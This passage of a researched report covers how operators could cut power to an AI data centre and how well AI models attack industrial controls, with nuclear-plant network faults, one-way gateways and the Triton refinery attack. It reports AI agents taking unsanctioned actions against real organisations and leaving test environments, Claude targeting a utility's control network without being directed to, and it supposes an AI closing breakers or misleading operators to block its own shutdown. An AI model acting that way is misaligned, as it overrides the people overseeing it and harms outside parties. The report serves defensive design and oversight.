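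Rehearsals would help with both the technical steps and the reluctance. South Korea's strategy committee describes exercises at Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, in which staff cut all power to the headquarters without warning to test whether the backup data centre could take over. A company official told the committee that such drills depend on the commitment of the organisation's head, because they interrupt services. An AI company could run similar drills to measure how long its own shutdown takes.

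A planned shutdown is even harder if the AI can interfere with it. With "command" access to the power equipment, the AI might close a breaker that someone had opened remotely. It could also mislead operators about which circuits were dead. People at the switchgear can guard against this by opening breakers by hand and locking them open, as electricians do before maintenance. The sentence from Barnett and colleagues is largely right for a site that has an independent means of cutting power and staff who have practised using it. For a site without these, it is more a description of what engineers could build than of what staff could do now.

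It also assumes that the AI is contained at a known site. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that finding the hardware a rogue AI is running on could be very difficult or effectively impossible. A large model may have copies in several data centres, and switching off one building would leave the copies elsewhere running.

### Legal duties to be able to shut down

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. The state legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that others had obtained. The developer would also have had to state in a written safety protocol when it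 would use this capability, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would separately have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. This duty came closer to covering the building's equipment, but the bill did not mention breakers, generators or batteries. An operator could have complied by using a software command, which might depend on the cluster manager that an AI had compromised. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

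California's replacement, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, focuses on government testing of advanced systems before release. None of the three sets requirements for the physical means of cutting power to an AI data centre. Legislators introduced many other AI bills in 2025 and 2026, so a less prominent one may include a shutdown duty. The EU AI Act's stop requirement for high-risk systems, which doesn't apply yet, covers the AI system and not the building's power supply.

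Fire and electrical safety rules cover the physical equipment instead, and South Korea has tightened its own since Daejeon. In February 2026 the government revised its standards for public data centres to require fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers, among other measures. It also planned to require public bodies with backup systems to hold realistic recovery drills at least once a year. On 3 December 2026 a committee of the science ministry approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data centre equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire*.

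These measures are meant to prevent fires and keep services running. They could also make it easier to shut down an AI, since separated batteries and practised staff help whoever has to cut the power. But backup systems that take over automatically at another site would make a shutdown harder unless the shutdown plan covered that site too.

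## How AI models perform against simulated industrial controls

An AI's ability to interfere with a shutdown, or with any other safety function on a network, depends partly on how well it can attack industrial controls. Researchers have begun to measure this skill, and hackers have begun to use it. Both kinds of evidence mostly concern what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. Whether a model would attack without instructions is a separate question, as is whether one has ever done so at the facility where it runs.

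### The Cooling Tower range

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or programs can carry out attacks without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the usual tests, short hacking puzzles, were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

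In spring 2026 the institute was using two ranges. In The Last Ones, a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In Cooling Tower, it has to attack an industrial control system in seven steps, and it must get through ordinary IT systems first. An AI workload trying to reach a building's controllers would also have to get through IT systems first.

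The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. In the spring tests it could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, Anthropic, considered too powerful for general release. The model could not complete Cooling Tower. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it got stuck on the IT sections, so the failure doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, and The Decoder reports that it too stopped at the IT steps.

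The first success came two weeks later, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates the announcement to a Wednesday, which was 13 May. The table also includes Zero Energy, a harder company network that the institute built later.

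| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | None |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| 13 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| 13 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
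| 1 December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, gives a figure of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, while the institute's May post gives 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference of one means little, and the 3-in-10 success rate on Cooling Tower is just as imprecise.

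Both models failed in April before they reached the industrial equipment, so their scores are almost no evidence of how they would have handled it. The failures are therefore limited reassurance for an AI facility, where an operations agent that already held the cluster manager's credentials could skip much of the IT part.

Every model starts inside the network, which makes the range easier than a real attack by an outside hacker. This starting point is closer to the actual situation of an AI that runs on the facility's own servers, although a well-run facility would give that AI much less to exploit than a deliberately vulnerable test network does.

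### What a simulated plant leaves out

The most obvious thing missing from the simulations is live defenders. A real site may have staff and software watching for intruders, and one alert could be enough for someone to disconnect the machine that triggered it. The AI Security Institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Ten attempts at one range also can't show how well a model would do at an unfamiliar plant. Data centres combine equipment from many manufacturers, and contractors program it differently at each site. An attacker who misunderstood a label might shut down the wrong rack.

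The delay between an attack and the damage it causes is harder to simulate usefully, because its effect depends on what people do in the meantime. A server room takes time to overheat, as in the Dublin accident, so an attacker would have to keep the cooling off without anyone stepping in. Opening a breaker takes effect at once, so people have no time to intervene.

Taking over a plant's computers doesn't give an attacker control of its hardwired interlocks. The institute's scores count the steps a model completes, so they can't show whether an independent trip would have prevented the damage. But an independent trip is little help against an attacker who wants to stop the equipment, because a false trip also stops it.

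### Why the older scores understate current models

All four omissions are reasonable criticisms of these tests. But the scores also understate what models can do, because models keep improving and the tests restrict them. The AI Security Institute found that performance on its ranges was still rising when models reached the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to rise further with a higher limit.

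The institute separately estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend implied. The institute cautions that the exact rate is uncertain because it has few very long tasks and few human timings for them, but the tasks models can complete are clearly getting longer.

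The newest evidence comes from the Zero Energy range. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it on every run. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

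Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It cautions that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

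Zero Energy simulates a company's network, not an industrial plant, so these results don't update the Cooling Tower score, but they suggest that newer models would score higher. The spring models failed Cooling Tower on its IT steps, and the newest models have become much better at attacking IT networks. The best models of December 2026 would probably achieve a success rate well above 3 in 10.

### Tests in industrial laboratories

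Other researchers have tested models on industrial equipment itself. In October 2026 the US consulting firm Booz Allen reported on its tests of AI agents in an isolated OT laboratory. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) writes that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one measurement, agents that started from a breach at the edge of the network reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

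This considerably weakens the objection about unfamiliar equipment. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in alarming results, and moving equipment in a laboratory is easier than causing damage at a working plant, where staff or separate trips can stop it. But no other published test comes closer to showing what a model could do once it reached a building's actuators.

A month earlier, a report on tests of water utility controllers had shown that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the devices, according to *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026).

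Defenders use the same ability. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built an agent on Claude to reconstruct reported cyberattacks and test defences against them (PNNL, January 2026). In simulated attacks on a water treatment plant, the agent completed sequences of more than 100 steps in three hours, according to AFCEA, an association for military and government technology staff. Anthropic, which took part in the project, writes that a human expert would have needed far longer. Rebuilding an attack that someone has already described is easier than devising one, so the 100 steps aren't comparable with Cooling Tower's seven.

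### Intrusions in which people used AI

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an attack on the water and drainage utility for Monterrey, Mexico, part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the findings. The attacker broke into the utility's IT network in January and tried to reach its operational technology (OT) from there. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the OT, so no physical equipment moved.

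Dragos concluded that AI had made the attacker much faster but had not supplied any new way to attack industrial equipment. It also said it had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in a real attack. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but it predates the attacks of summer 2026.

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that the attackers' tools could read and change the controllers' programs, which is the "reprogram" degree of access. The agencies believed the attackers were studying their targets to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes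 the activity as mainly scouting and testing rather than confirmed destruction.

Paganini (2026) points out in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* that the warning includes safety controllers, which makes it particularly relevant to interlocks. Hackers had already attacked equipment of this kind in 2017 (a later section covers that case). The agencies gave mostly ordinary advice: keep controllers off the internet, separate OT from IT, and restrict who can reach them.

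Other attacks that summer did have physical effects, but it is unclear whether the attackers used AI. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and operate their equipment by hand. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, adds that switching to manual operation took their systems offline. The utilities could still operate manually, a fallback that CISA asks operators to preserve in its guidance on AI in OT.

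Sabin (2026) writes in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the hackers changed the water pressure in some towns. She also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. The kind of plant and the devices involved remain unknown. According to Sabin, the AI-generated script in the August warning targeted a device that was key to the attacks on US water systems. This makes it plausible, but does not establish, that AI contributed to the physical effects.

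Experts who spoke to Sabin thought AI was reducing the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment, but not fundamentally changing how they break in. Attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it, and that effort gave obscure industrial equipment much of its protection. Building controls were protected in the same way, so data centre operators shouldn't count on obscurity either.

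The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December 2026, saying that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

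The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) stresses that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, while *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes the attacks as almost entirely automated. Both descriptions can be true if a person picks the victim and the software does most of the rest. The FBI describes automated work ranging from scouting a network to stealing its data, which is evidence that AI can carry out much of an intrusion, but not that it has operated a breaker or a valve.

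### Acting without instructions

In all these attacks, a person had decided to break in somewhere, so they don't show whether a model would attack industrial controls on its own. The Monterrey case comes closest. The attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment and had asked Claude to gather information across the utility's IT network. While helping with that break-in, Claude identified the gateway to the OT network, judged it a valuable target and looked for ways in, without being directed to the industrial controls.

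In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times across several models. The institute's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. DataCentreNews UK reports that the institute attributed this to the agent continuing to pursue its assigned objective and trying routes its operators never intended.

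Developers and evaluators have reported models leaving test environments or being hard to contain. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the July incident as one of several across the sector.

Ten runs in 122, or about 8%, isn't a general rate of misbehaviour, because the institute had disabled some safety filters, given the agents internet access and set them a hacking task. An agent managing a cooling plant would have a different job and, ideally, working safeguards. The explanation for the behaviour is more worrying than the percentage, since it requires no hostility or wish to survive. An agent ordered to finish a long training run might treat an interlock that keeps stopping the servers as another obstacle. None of the published tests described here has tried that situation, though testing it on a simulated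 building would be fairly cheap.

None of these tests or intrusions involved an AI tampering with its own facility's safety equipment. People directed the models at other organisations or at equipment set up for testing, and the July incident affected outsiders on the internet. An attempt at a real facility might be hard to recognise, because a false isolation request from the cluster manager's account would look routine.

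## Network faults at three US nuclear plants and the one-way rule

US nuclear plants dealt with network faults in their control systems long before AI data centres existed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, publishes records of these faults. In three events between 2003 and 2008, a plant lost equipment even though nobody was trying to damage it. The industry eventually responded by letting data leave a plant's most protected systems but blocking commands from entering them.

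### Davis-Besse: a line behind the firewall

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected the networks of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The worm copied itself from server to server, creating so much traffic that the plant's computers couldn't communicate. The plant had lost its safety parameter display by 16:50, according to an NRC (2003) notice to other operators. This display, which collects the readings operators need to judge the reactor's condition, was out for 4 hours 50 minutes. The plant process computer failed by 17:13 and was out for 6 hours 9 minutes.

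The plant's control and protection functions kept working, so the NRC did not consider the event significant, although the losses made the operators' work harder. An analogue backup for the safety display was also unaffected, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The reactor had been off since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its lid. If it had been running, the operators would have had much more to watch on the backup instruments.

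The company's firewall had a rule that would have stopped the worm, but a consultant who supplied software for one of the company's servers had a private line that joined the office network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server, came in over that line, and spread from the office network to the plant network.

The company had received warnings about both weaknesses. In February 2002 the NRC alerted operators to outside connections that bypassed their protections. The company's IT staff handled that order but didn't tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a fix for the software flaw six months before the infection. Data centres often have a similar division between the people who run the servers and the people who run the building, and many also let outside vendors into their internal networks.

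The plant's owner later required staff to document every outside connection and put a firewall between the office and plant networks. The NRC's notice came seven months after the infection. CBS News reported that the owner had only recently acknowledged the disruption and that the recommended precautions were not mandatory. If a regulator can learn of a network fault this late in such a closely watched industry, the public record of similar faults at data centres is probably far from complete.

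### Browns Ferry: too much traffic on an internal network

On 19 August 2006, Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama lost both recirculation pumps, which push water through the reactor core. This left the reactor with too much power for the reduced flow, which can make reactors of this type unstable. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required.

The controllers that set the speed of the two pumps had stopped responding. Another controller had failed at the same moment, on equipment that The Register (2007) describes as essentially a water softener. According to the NRC (2007), all the controllers shared the plant's internal network. On a basic network, some messages go to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them even if they are meant for another. Too many can slow a device or lock it up. Staff tested the pump controllers and confirmed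 that heavy traffic could make them fail, at levels the existing network could carry.

The Register reported that the water treatment controller appeared to have flooded the network. The NRC was more cautious, because the controller's manufacturer thought its failure was probably a symptom rather than the cause. In July 2007 the NRC's chairman told members of Congress that the source of the traffic was still unknown (NRC, 2007). He was confident that it was not an attack, because the network had no connection outside the plant and nobody could reach the controllers remotely.

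A spokesman for the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also told The Register that the network was isolated, but added that it was connected to "a very large number of controllers and devices in the plant". An air gap around the plant could not have prevented the failure, because the network already had no outside connection and the hazard came from these internal ones.

All the safety systems worked, but the NRC wrote that the event had "unnecessarily challenged" them. Before restarting the reactor, the owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network, and did the same at Unit 2. It also installed firewalls to limit traffic to such controllers. Neither the NRC's notice nor its chairman's letter gives the length of the outage.

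The Browns Ferry fault shows that the four degrees of access used so far are incomplete. Even if a server cannot read a controller's data, request an action, send a command or change its program, the server's traffic could still stop the controller from working if they share a network. The coolant pumps in an AI data centre could fail in this way, and a second pump would not help if the same flood of messages could lock up both controllers.

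### Hatch: a real trip with an unnecessary cause

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch plant in Georgia was running at full power when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water that the reactor boils into steam. The reactor shut down, and the operator notified the NRC less than three hours later, while the cause was still under investigation, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008). The best-known explanation, that a software update on a business computer caused the shutdown, is plausible but rests on later press accounts.

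According to the same report, an automatic trip inserted all the control rods as the water level in the reactor fell, which stopped the nuclear reaction. The level continued to fall until two backup systems started pumping in water. At its lowest, the water was still about 90 inches (2.3 metres) above the top of the fuel. One backup system delivered an unsteady flow, which settled after the operators took manual control, and everything else worked as intended.

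The unit was restarting and had reached 3% power by the morning of 10 March, less than three days later, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for March 10, 2008* (2008).

The water level at Hatch really had dropped, so the trip was valid. If the press accounts are right, a change to an office computer had needlessly interrupted the feedwater, and nobody had treated the connection between that computer and the plant's controls as a hazard. Similarly, the pumps at Browns Ferry stopped although nothing was wrong with them, and the shutdown that followed was the correct response.

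Stopping equipment without cause is a failure even when it leads to a safe state. Each unnecessary shutdown relies on the safety systems working, and at Hatch a person had to assist one of them. A reactor also keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling.

A false trip at a data centre is less serious, but it could still do indirect harm. Staff who had lost several days of work to false leak alarms might disconnect the sensor and then miss a real leak.

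### The NRC's rule and its security levels

Before any of these events, NRC regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication", according to the agency's 2003 statement about Davis-Besse, quoted by OODA Loop (2003). The NRC also required safety systems to keep working when other equipment failed. These requirements may explain why the plants' protection functions performed well, but they did not prevent problems in equipment with a lower safety classification. At Browns Ferry, none of the failed controllers counted as safety-related.

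A broader rule, 10 CFR 73.54, followed in 2009. The NRC report *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cyber Security Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power Reactors* traces it to security orders that the agency issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The rule requires operators to protect computers and networks from attacks that could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. Each operator must identify which of its digital equipment needs protection and submit a security plan, which becomes part of the plant's licence once the NRC approves it.

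In 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that the rule also covered equipment in the rest of the plant with a bearing on radiological safety, according to the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants Licensed*. This extension was important because a fault in ordinary equipment can force a reactor to shut down, as the loss of feedwater did at Hatch. The rule addresses attacks, but separating networks can also stop accidents from spreading.

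10 CFR 73.54 sets the result operators must achieve and leaves the method to them. Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC published in January 2010 and revised in February 2023, describes one method the agency accepts. It recommends dividing a plant's networks into security levels, with public networks on the outside, the company's office network further in, and the systems most important to safety and security at the most protected level.

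*Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste Sector Cyberdependencies* (2015), a note from the US Department of Homeland Security, explains that data may travel only outwards between the most protected levels, although some may travel inwards between the outer levels. An office computer could therefore display a temperature from the reactor but could not send back a setpoint.

Operators can enforce the one-way rule with a one-way gateway or with firewall-like software. The gateway is stronger, because a firewall applies rules that someone can change or get wrong. DHS reports that the nuclear industry voluntarily committed to the stricter kind of isolation for the safety and security systems of all US power reactors, including those under construction. DHS considers the industry's standard of care comparable to the protection of classified government networks, but not perfect.

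### How a one-way gateway works

A typical one-way gateway, also called a data diode, sends data as light through an optical fibre. The protected side has a light source but no detector, and the outer side has only the detector, so no message can enter from outside, whatever it contains. To reverse the flow, someone would have to go to the gateway and change the hardware.

Ordinary network software doesn't work over a link like this. The receiver of a file normally acknowledges each part, and the sender repeats any part that goes missing, but no acknowledgement can come back through a one-way gateway. A program on the protected side therefore accepts the data in place of the final destination and sends it through the gateway, and a second program on the outside reassembles it.

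The sender can number its messages and send each one several times. The numbers let the receiver detect a gap, but it can't request the missing message, and the sender can't determine whether the receiver is working. These limits are acceptable for a slowly changing temperature that is sent every few seconds, but less so for a leak alarm. The protected side should therefore never depend on someone outside having received an alarm.

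Remote support also becomes harder. An engineer at a pump manufacturer could watch the pump's readings from another country but couldn't log in to repair its controller. The engineer would have to travel to the site or guide staff there through the repair by phone.

Software updates have the same problem, because staff have to carry them in on a laptop or a USB drive. Those devices can bring in malware, so DHS lists controls on portable media and maintenance laptops among the safeguards at reactors. Slow updates are somewhat less dangerous behind a one-way gateway, since an outsider can't reach a flawed controller over the network, but an infected laptop could still compromise it.

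A one-way gateway between the office and plant networks would have helped in some of the three nuclear events but not in all of them:

| Event | Would the gateway have prevented it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Yes, if it was the only link between the two networks | The worm reached the plant from the office network |
| Browns Ferry, 2006 | No | The traffic was on the plant's internal network |
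| Hatch, 2008 | Probably, if the press accounts of the cause are right | An update on the office side could not have affected the plant's controls |

A gateway controls traffic only on the cable it is attached to. If the consultant at Davis-Besse had plugged his line into the plant network, it would have bypassed a gateway just as it bypassed the firewall. Operators therefore still need a complete list of connections. Browns Ferry needed separation inside the plant, which the owner provided by taking the pump controllers off the shared network.

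### Applying the rule to an AI data centre

A hall of liquid-cooled AI racks could have its leak sensors, coolant valves, breakers and the controller that links them at the most protected level, with the cluster manager and AI servers outside it. A one-way gateway would send the servers the building's temperatures, coolant flows, leak alarms and breaker positions, and would carry no messages back.

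If a hose starts to drip at the back of a rack, a sensing rope gets wet, and the building's controller opens the rack's breakers and closes its coolant valves. The alarm goes out through the gateway, and the cluster manager moves the rack's work to other machines. The controller doesn't need a reply, so the one-way rule causes very little trouble here.

A leak inside a tray is harder to handle, because the sensors that detect it report to the server side. In NVIDIA's design, the cluster manager could send the building a request to isolate the rack, but here that request cannot get through the gateway. A compute tray can still shut itself down, and the cluster manager can still turn off the rack's power shelves, which are on its side of the gateway. But the building's breakers stay closed, and coolant keeps flowing until enough liquid escapes to wet a leak-detection rope.

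The building side therefore needs its own sensors inside the trays, or close enough to catch a leak early. Every tray would need another cable and connector, and the rack's manufacturer would have to agree to the change. An operator could instead accept a slower response to leaks inside trays, which might be reasonable if the power shelves reliably turn off and the only remaining risk is spilled coolant.

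In return, the gateway greatly limits what an AI could do to the building. An AI that took over the cluster manager could turn off servers, but it couldn't open a building breaker, close a valve or change the leak controller's program. It also couldn't flood the protected network with traffic, so the servers couldn't cause a failure like the one at Browns Ferry. The AI could still make the racks hotter by running them harder, but the building's own sensors would detect the heat, and a trip that worked independently of the servers would respond.

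A strict one-way rule would also exclude AI agents that adjust the cooling, because their requests have to travel inwards. A possible compromise, based on the nuclear industry's use of several levels, is to put the ordinary cooling controller at a middle level, where it accepts requests within fixed limits. The most protected level would hold the leak response, the power cut-off and a high-temperature trip with separate sensors. A bad request could then waste energy or warm the racks, but it couldn't disable the trip.

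NVIDIA's DSX Exchange would be fairly easy to adapt for the outward data, because the building management system posts its readings without needing a request. The message broker, or a copy of it, would need to be outside the gateway so that programs on the servers could subscribe.

### Fast-changing racks and fixed signals

Critics of this approach can point out that AI racks change much faster than reactors. DHS notes that most control systems in nuclear plants date from before internet connectivity. An AI company may install a new generation of racks every few years, each with different sensors, power needs and cooling. If staff had to carry every update through the gateway by hand, they would fall behind. Someone under pressure to finish a job might then add an unofficial connection like the consultant's line.

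The racks and the building's control systems also need to send information to each other. After an outage like Facebook's in 2021, the building's systems need data on how much load is about to return. Before planned work on a coolant pipe, they need confirmation that the servers have stopped.

Much of this coordination needs only a few signals, such as "this rack has a leak" and "this rack is off", which mean the same thing from one generation of racks to the next. Each signal can have its own pair of wires. A switch in the rack closes the circuit, and a relay on the building side responds. Whoever controls the rack can't use those wires to send a setpoint, a new program or a message to other equipment. The manufacturer can redesign the rest of the rack as long as it keeps the same switch.

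A hardwired leak signal is an exception to the one-way rule, since it lets something on the server side cause an action in the building. It is safe because it can cause only one action, at one rack. But if software in the rack operates the switch, an intruder could report false leaks in every rack at once and shut down the hall. Connecting the leak sensor directly to the switch would prevent this, although a faulty sensor could still cause a false trip.

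Operators should treat signals that restore power or reopen valves more cautiously than signals that shut things off, because a false all-clear could send electricity into wet equipment, while a false leak signal puts the rack into its safe state. Operators could require someone to inspect the rack and reset the relay by hand.

Fixed signals work well for leaks and power but poorly for continuous cooling control, where the useful message is a number that may change every few seconds. Those requests fit better at the middle level. Wiring thousands of racks and testing every circuit would also cost more than using the existing network. An operator can keep that cost down by reserving the most protected level for functions that rarely change, such as leak response and the power cut-off.

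The NRC's practice of requiring a result and leaving the method open would suit the fast-changing AI industry. A rule for AI facilities could require that no message from the servers be able to operate or reprogram the protected equipment. Each operator could then choose its own gateways, sensors and wires, and an inspector could test whether a message got through.

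## The 2017 Triton attack on safety controllers

In 2017 intruders attacked the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia by installing malware, now usually called Triton, on its controllers. In the three nuclear events, the shutdown systems kept working, and nobody was trying to stop them. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) calls Triton the first publicly reported malware to target a safety instrumented system.

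### What the safety controllers did

A refinery's ordinary control system holds temperatures, pressures and flows near their setpoints. The safety instrumented system shuts down the process only when a measurement passes a safety limit.

This refinery used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers to monitor equipment that included its burners and sulphur recovery unit. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that a malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gases.

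Engineers used to build safety systems with no connection to the rest of the plant's controls, according to NIST. Some modern safety systems exchange data with the control system, and a few products combine control and safety in one device. This integration lets operators see safety information alongside other plant data, but it also gives an intruder in the control system a way to reach the safety system.

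### From the office network to the safety system

Most of the public account comes from a US indictment, whose allegations no court has tested. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* dates the intrusion to between May and September 2017. According to Dark Reading's summary, the hackers first got into the company's office network, though the indictment doesn't explain how, and then moved to a server that stored records of the plant's readings. From there they used stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation on the control system's network that was also connected to the safety controllers.

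According to Jeffries and colleagues, the security company Mandiant investigated the attack and found that the intruders had been on the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. That doesn't fit a campaign that began in May 2017, and the published accounts don't explain the difference. On either timeline, the attacked company had months to notice the intruders.

The safety controllers were several hops from the internet, and this path to them did not require a direct connection. A count of exposed equipment like Claroty's would probably have missed them.

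The last barrier was a physical key that someone had to turn to the "program" position before some of the controllers would accept a new program. The key was supposed to keep anyone on the network from having the "reprogram" degree of access described earlier. But some controllers were already in program mode, and the intruders chose one of those. Nobody has published why they were in that mode, though leaving the key in that position saves an engineer a walk to the cabinet for every change.

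### Two shutdowns

The first attempt failed within minutes. The controller's own checks detected the foreign code, and the safety system responded by shutting the refinery down.

The specialists who supported the safety system did not recognise the first shutdown as the result of an attack. Several weeks later, the intruders installed a revised version of their malware on another controller that was also in program mode. Within hours, it had copied itself to other safety controllers. A safety feature again detected a problem, and the refinery shut down a second time. Jeffries and colleagues report that the company called in cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures, and that these specialists found the intruders.

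Both shutdowns were false trips with nothing wrong in the process, and the investigators thought the intruders had caused them by mistake. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* quotes FireEye, then Mandiant's parent company, as assessing with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage. The indictment goes further and alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to be operating normally. Networked interlocks are worrying because they can stop protecting a plant in this way without anyone noticing. The refinery learned of the attack only because the malware had a fault.

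The controllers' self-checks limited the harm to lost production when the attack could have caused a disaster. But they were the last safeguard that worked, and the intruders had two chances to learn from them. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware could do what its makers intended.

The intruders also returned after the second shutdown. According to Dark Reading, they broke into a server of business records to learn how the refinery had responded to the emergency, presumably to make recovery harder the next time.

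The missed diagnosis may be the most useful lesson for a data centre. When a breaker or valve trips for no obvious reason, operators naturally replace a part and restart. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training them to consider an attack as a possible cause of a fault. One simple check is to compare the controller's program with a trusted offline copy before returning the controller to service.

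### Who was responsible

Security Affairs blamed Iran in its headline, although its article noted that neither FireEye nor Dragos would say who was responsible. In 2018 FireEye concluded with high confidence that a Russian government laboratory, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, had developed the malware. Chemistry World reports that the evidence included a link to a professor at the institute and an internet address there. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020.

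In March 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The indictment also alleges that in 2018 he and others researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. The U.S. government offered a reward of up to $10 million for information leading to the arrest of Gladkikh or three other Russians charged in a separate case. The department notes that an indictment is only an allegation. The institute had publicly described the relevant part of its work as research into threats to infrastructure, which would make it defensive.

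The case against the Russian institute is much better supported than the early one against Iran. A security company and two US government departments reached the same conclusion, though they may have relied on some of the same evidence.

Hart Energy writes that earlier reports identified the refinery as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea, but Jeffries and colleagues say that nobody has confidently identified the company and that no company has come forward. In March 2022 the FBI warned that Triton remained a threat to industrial controls, according to WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities.

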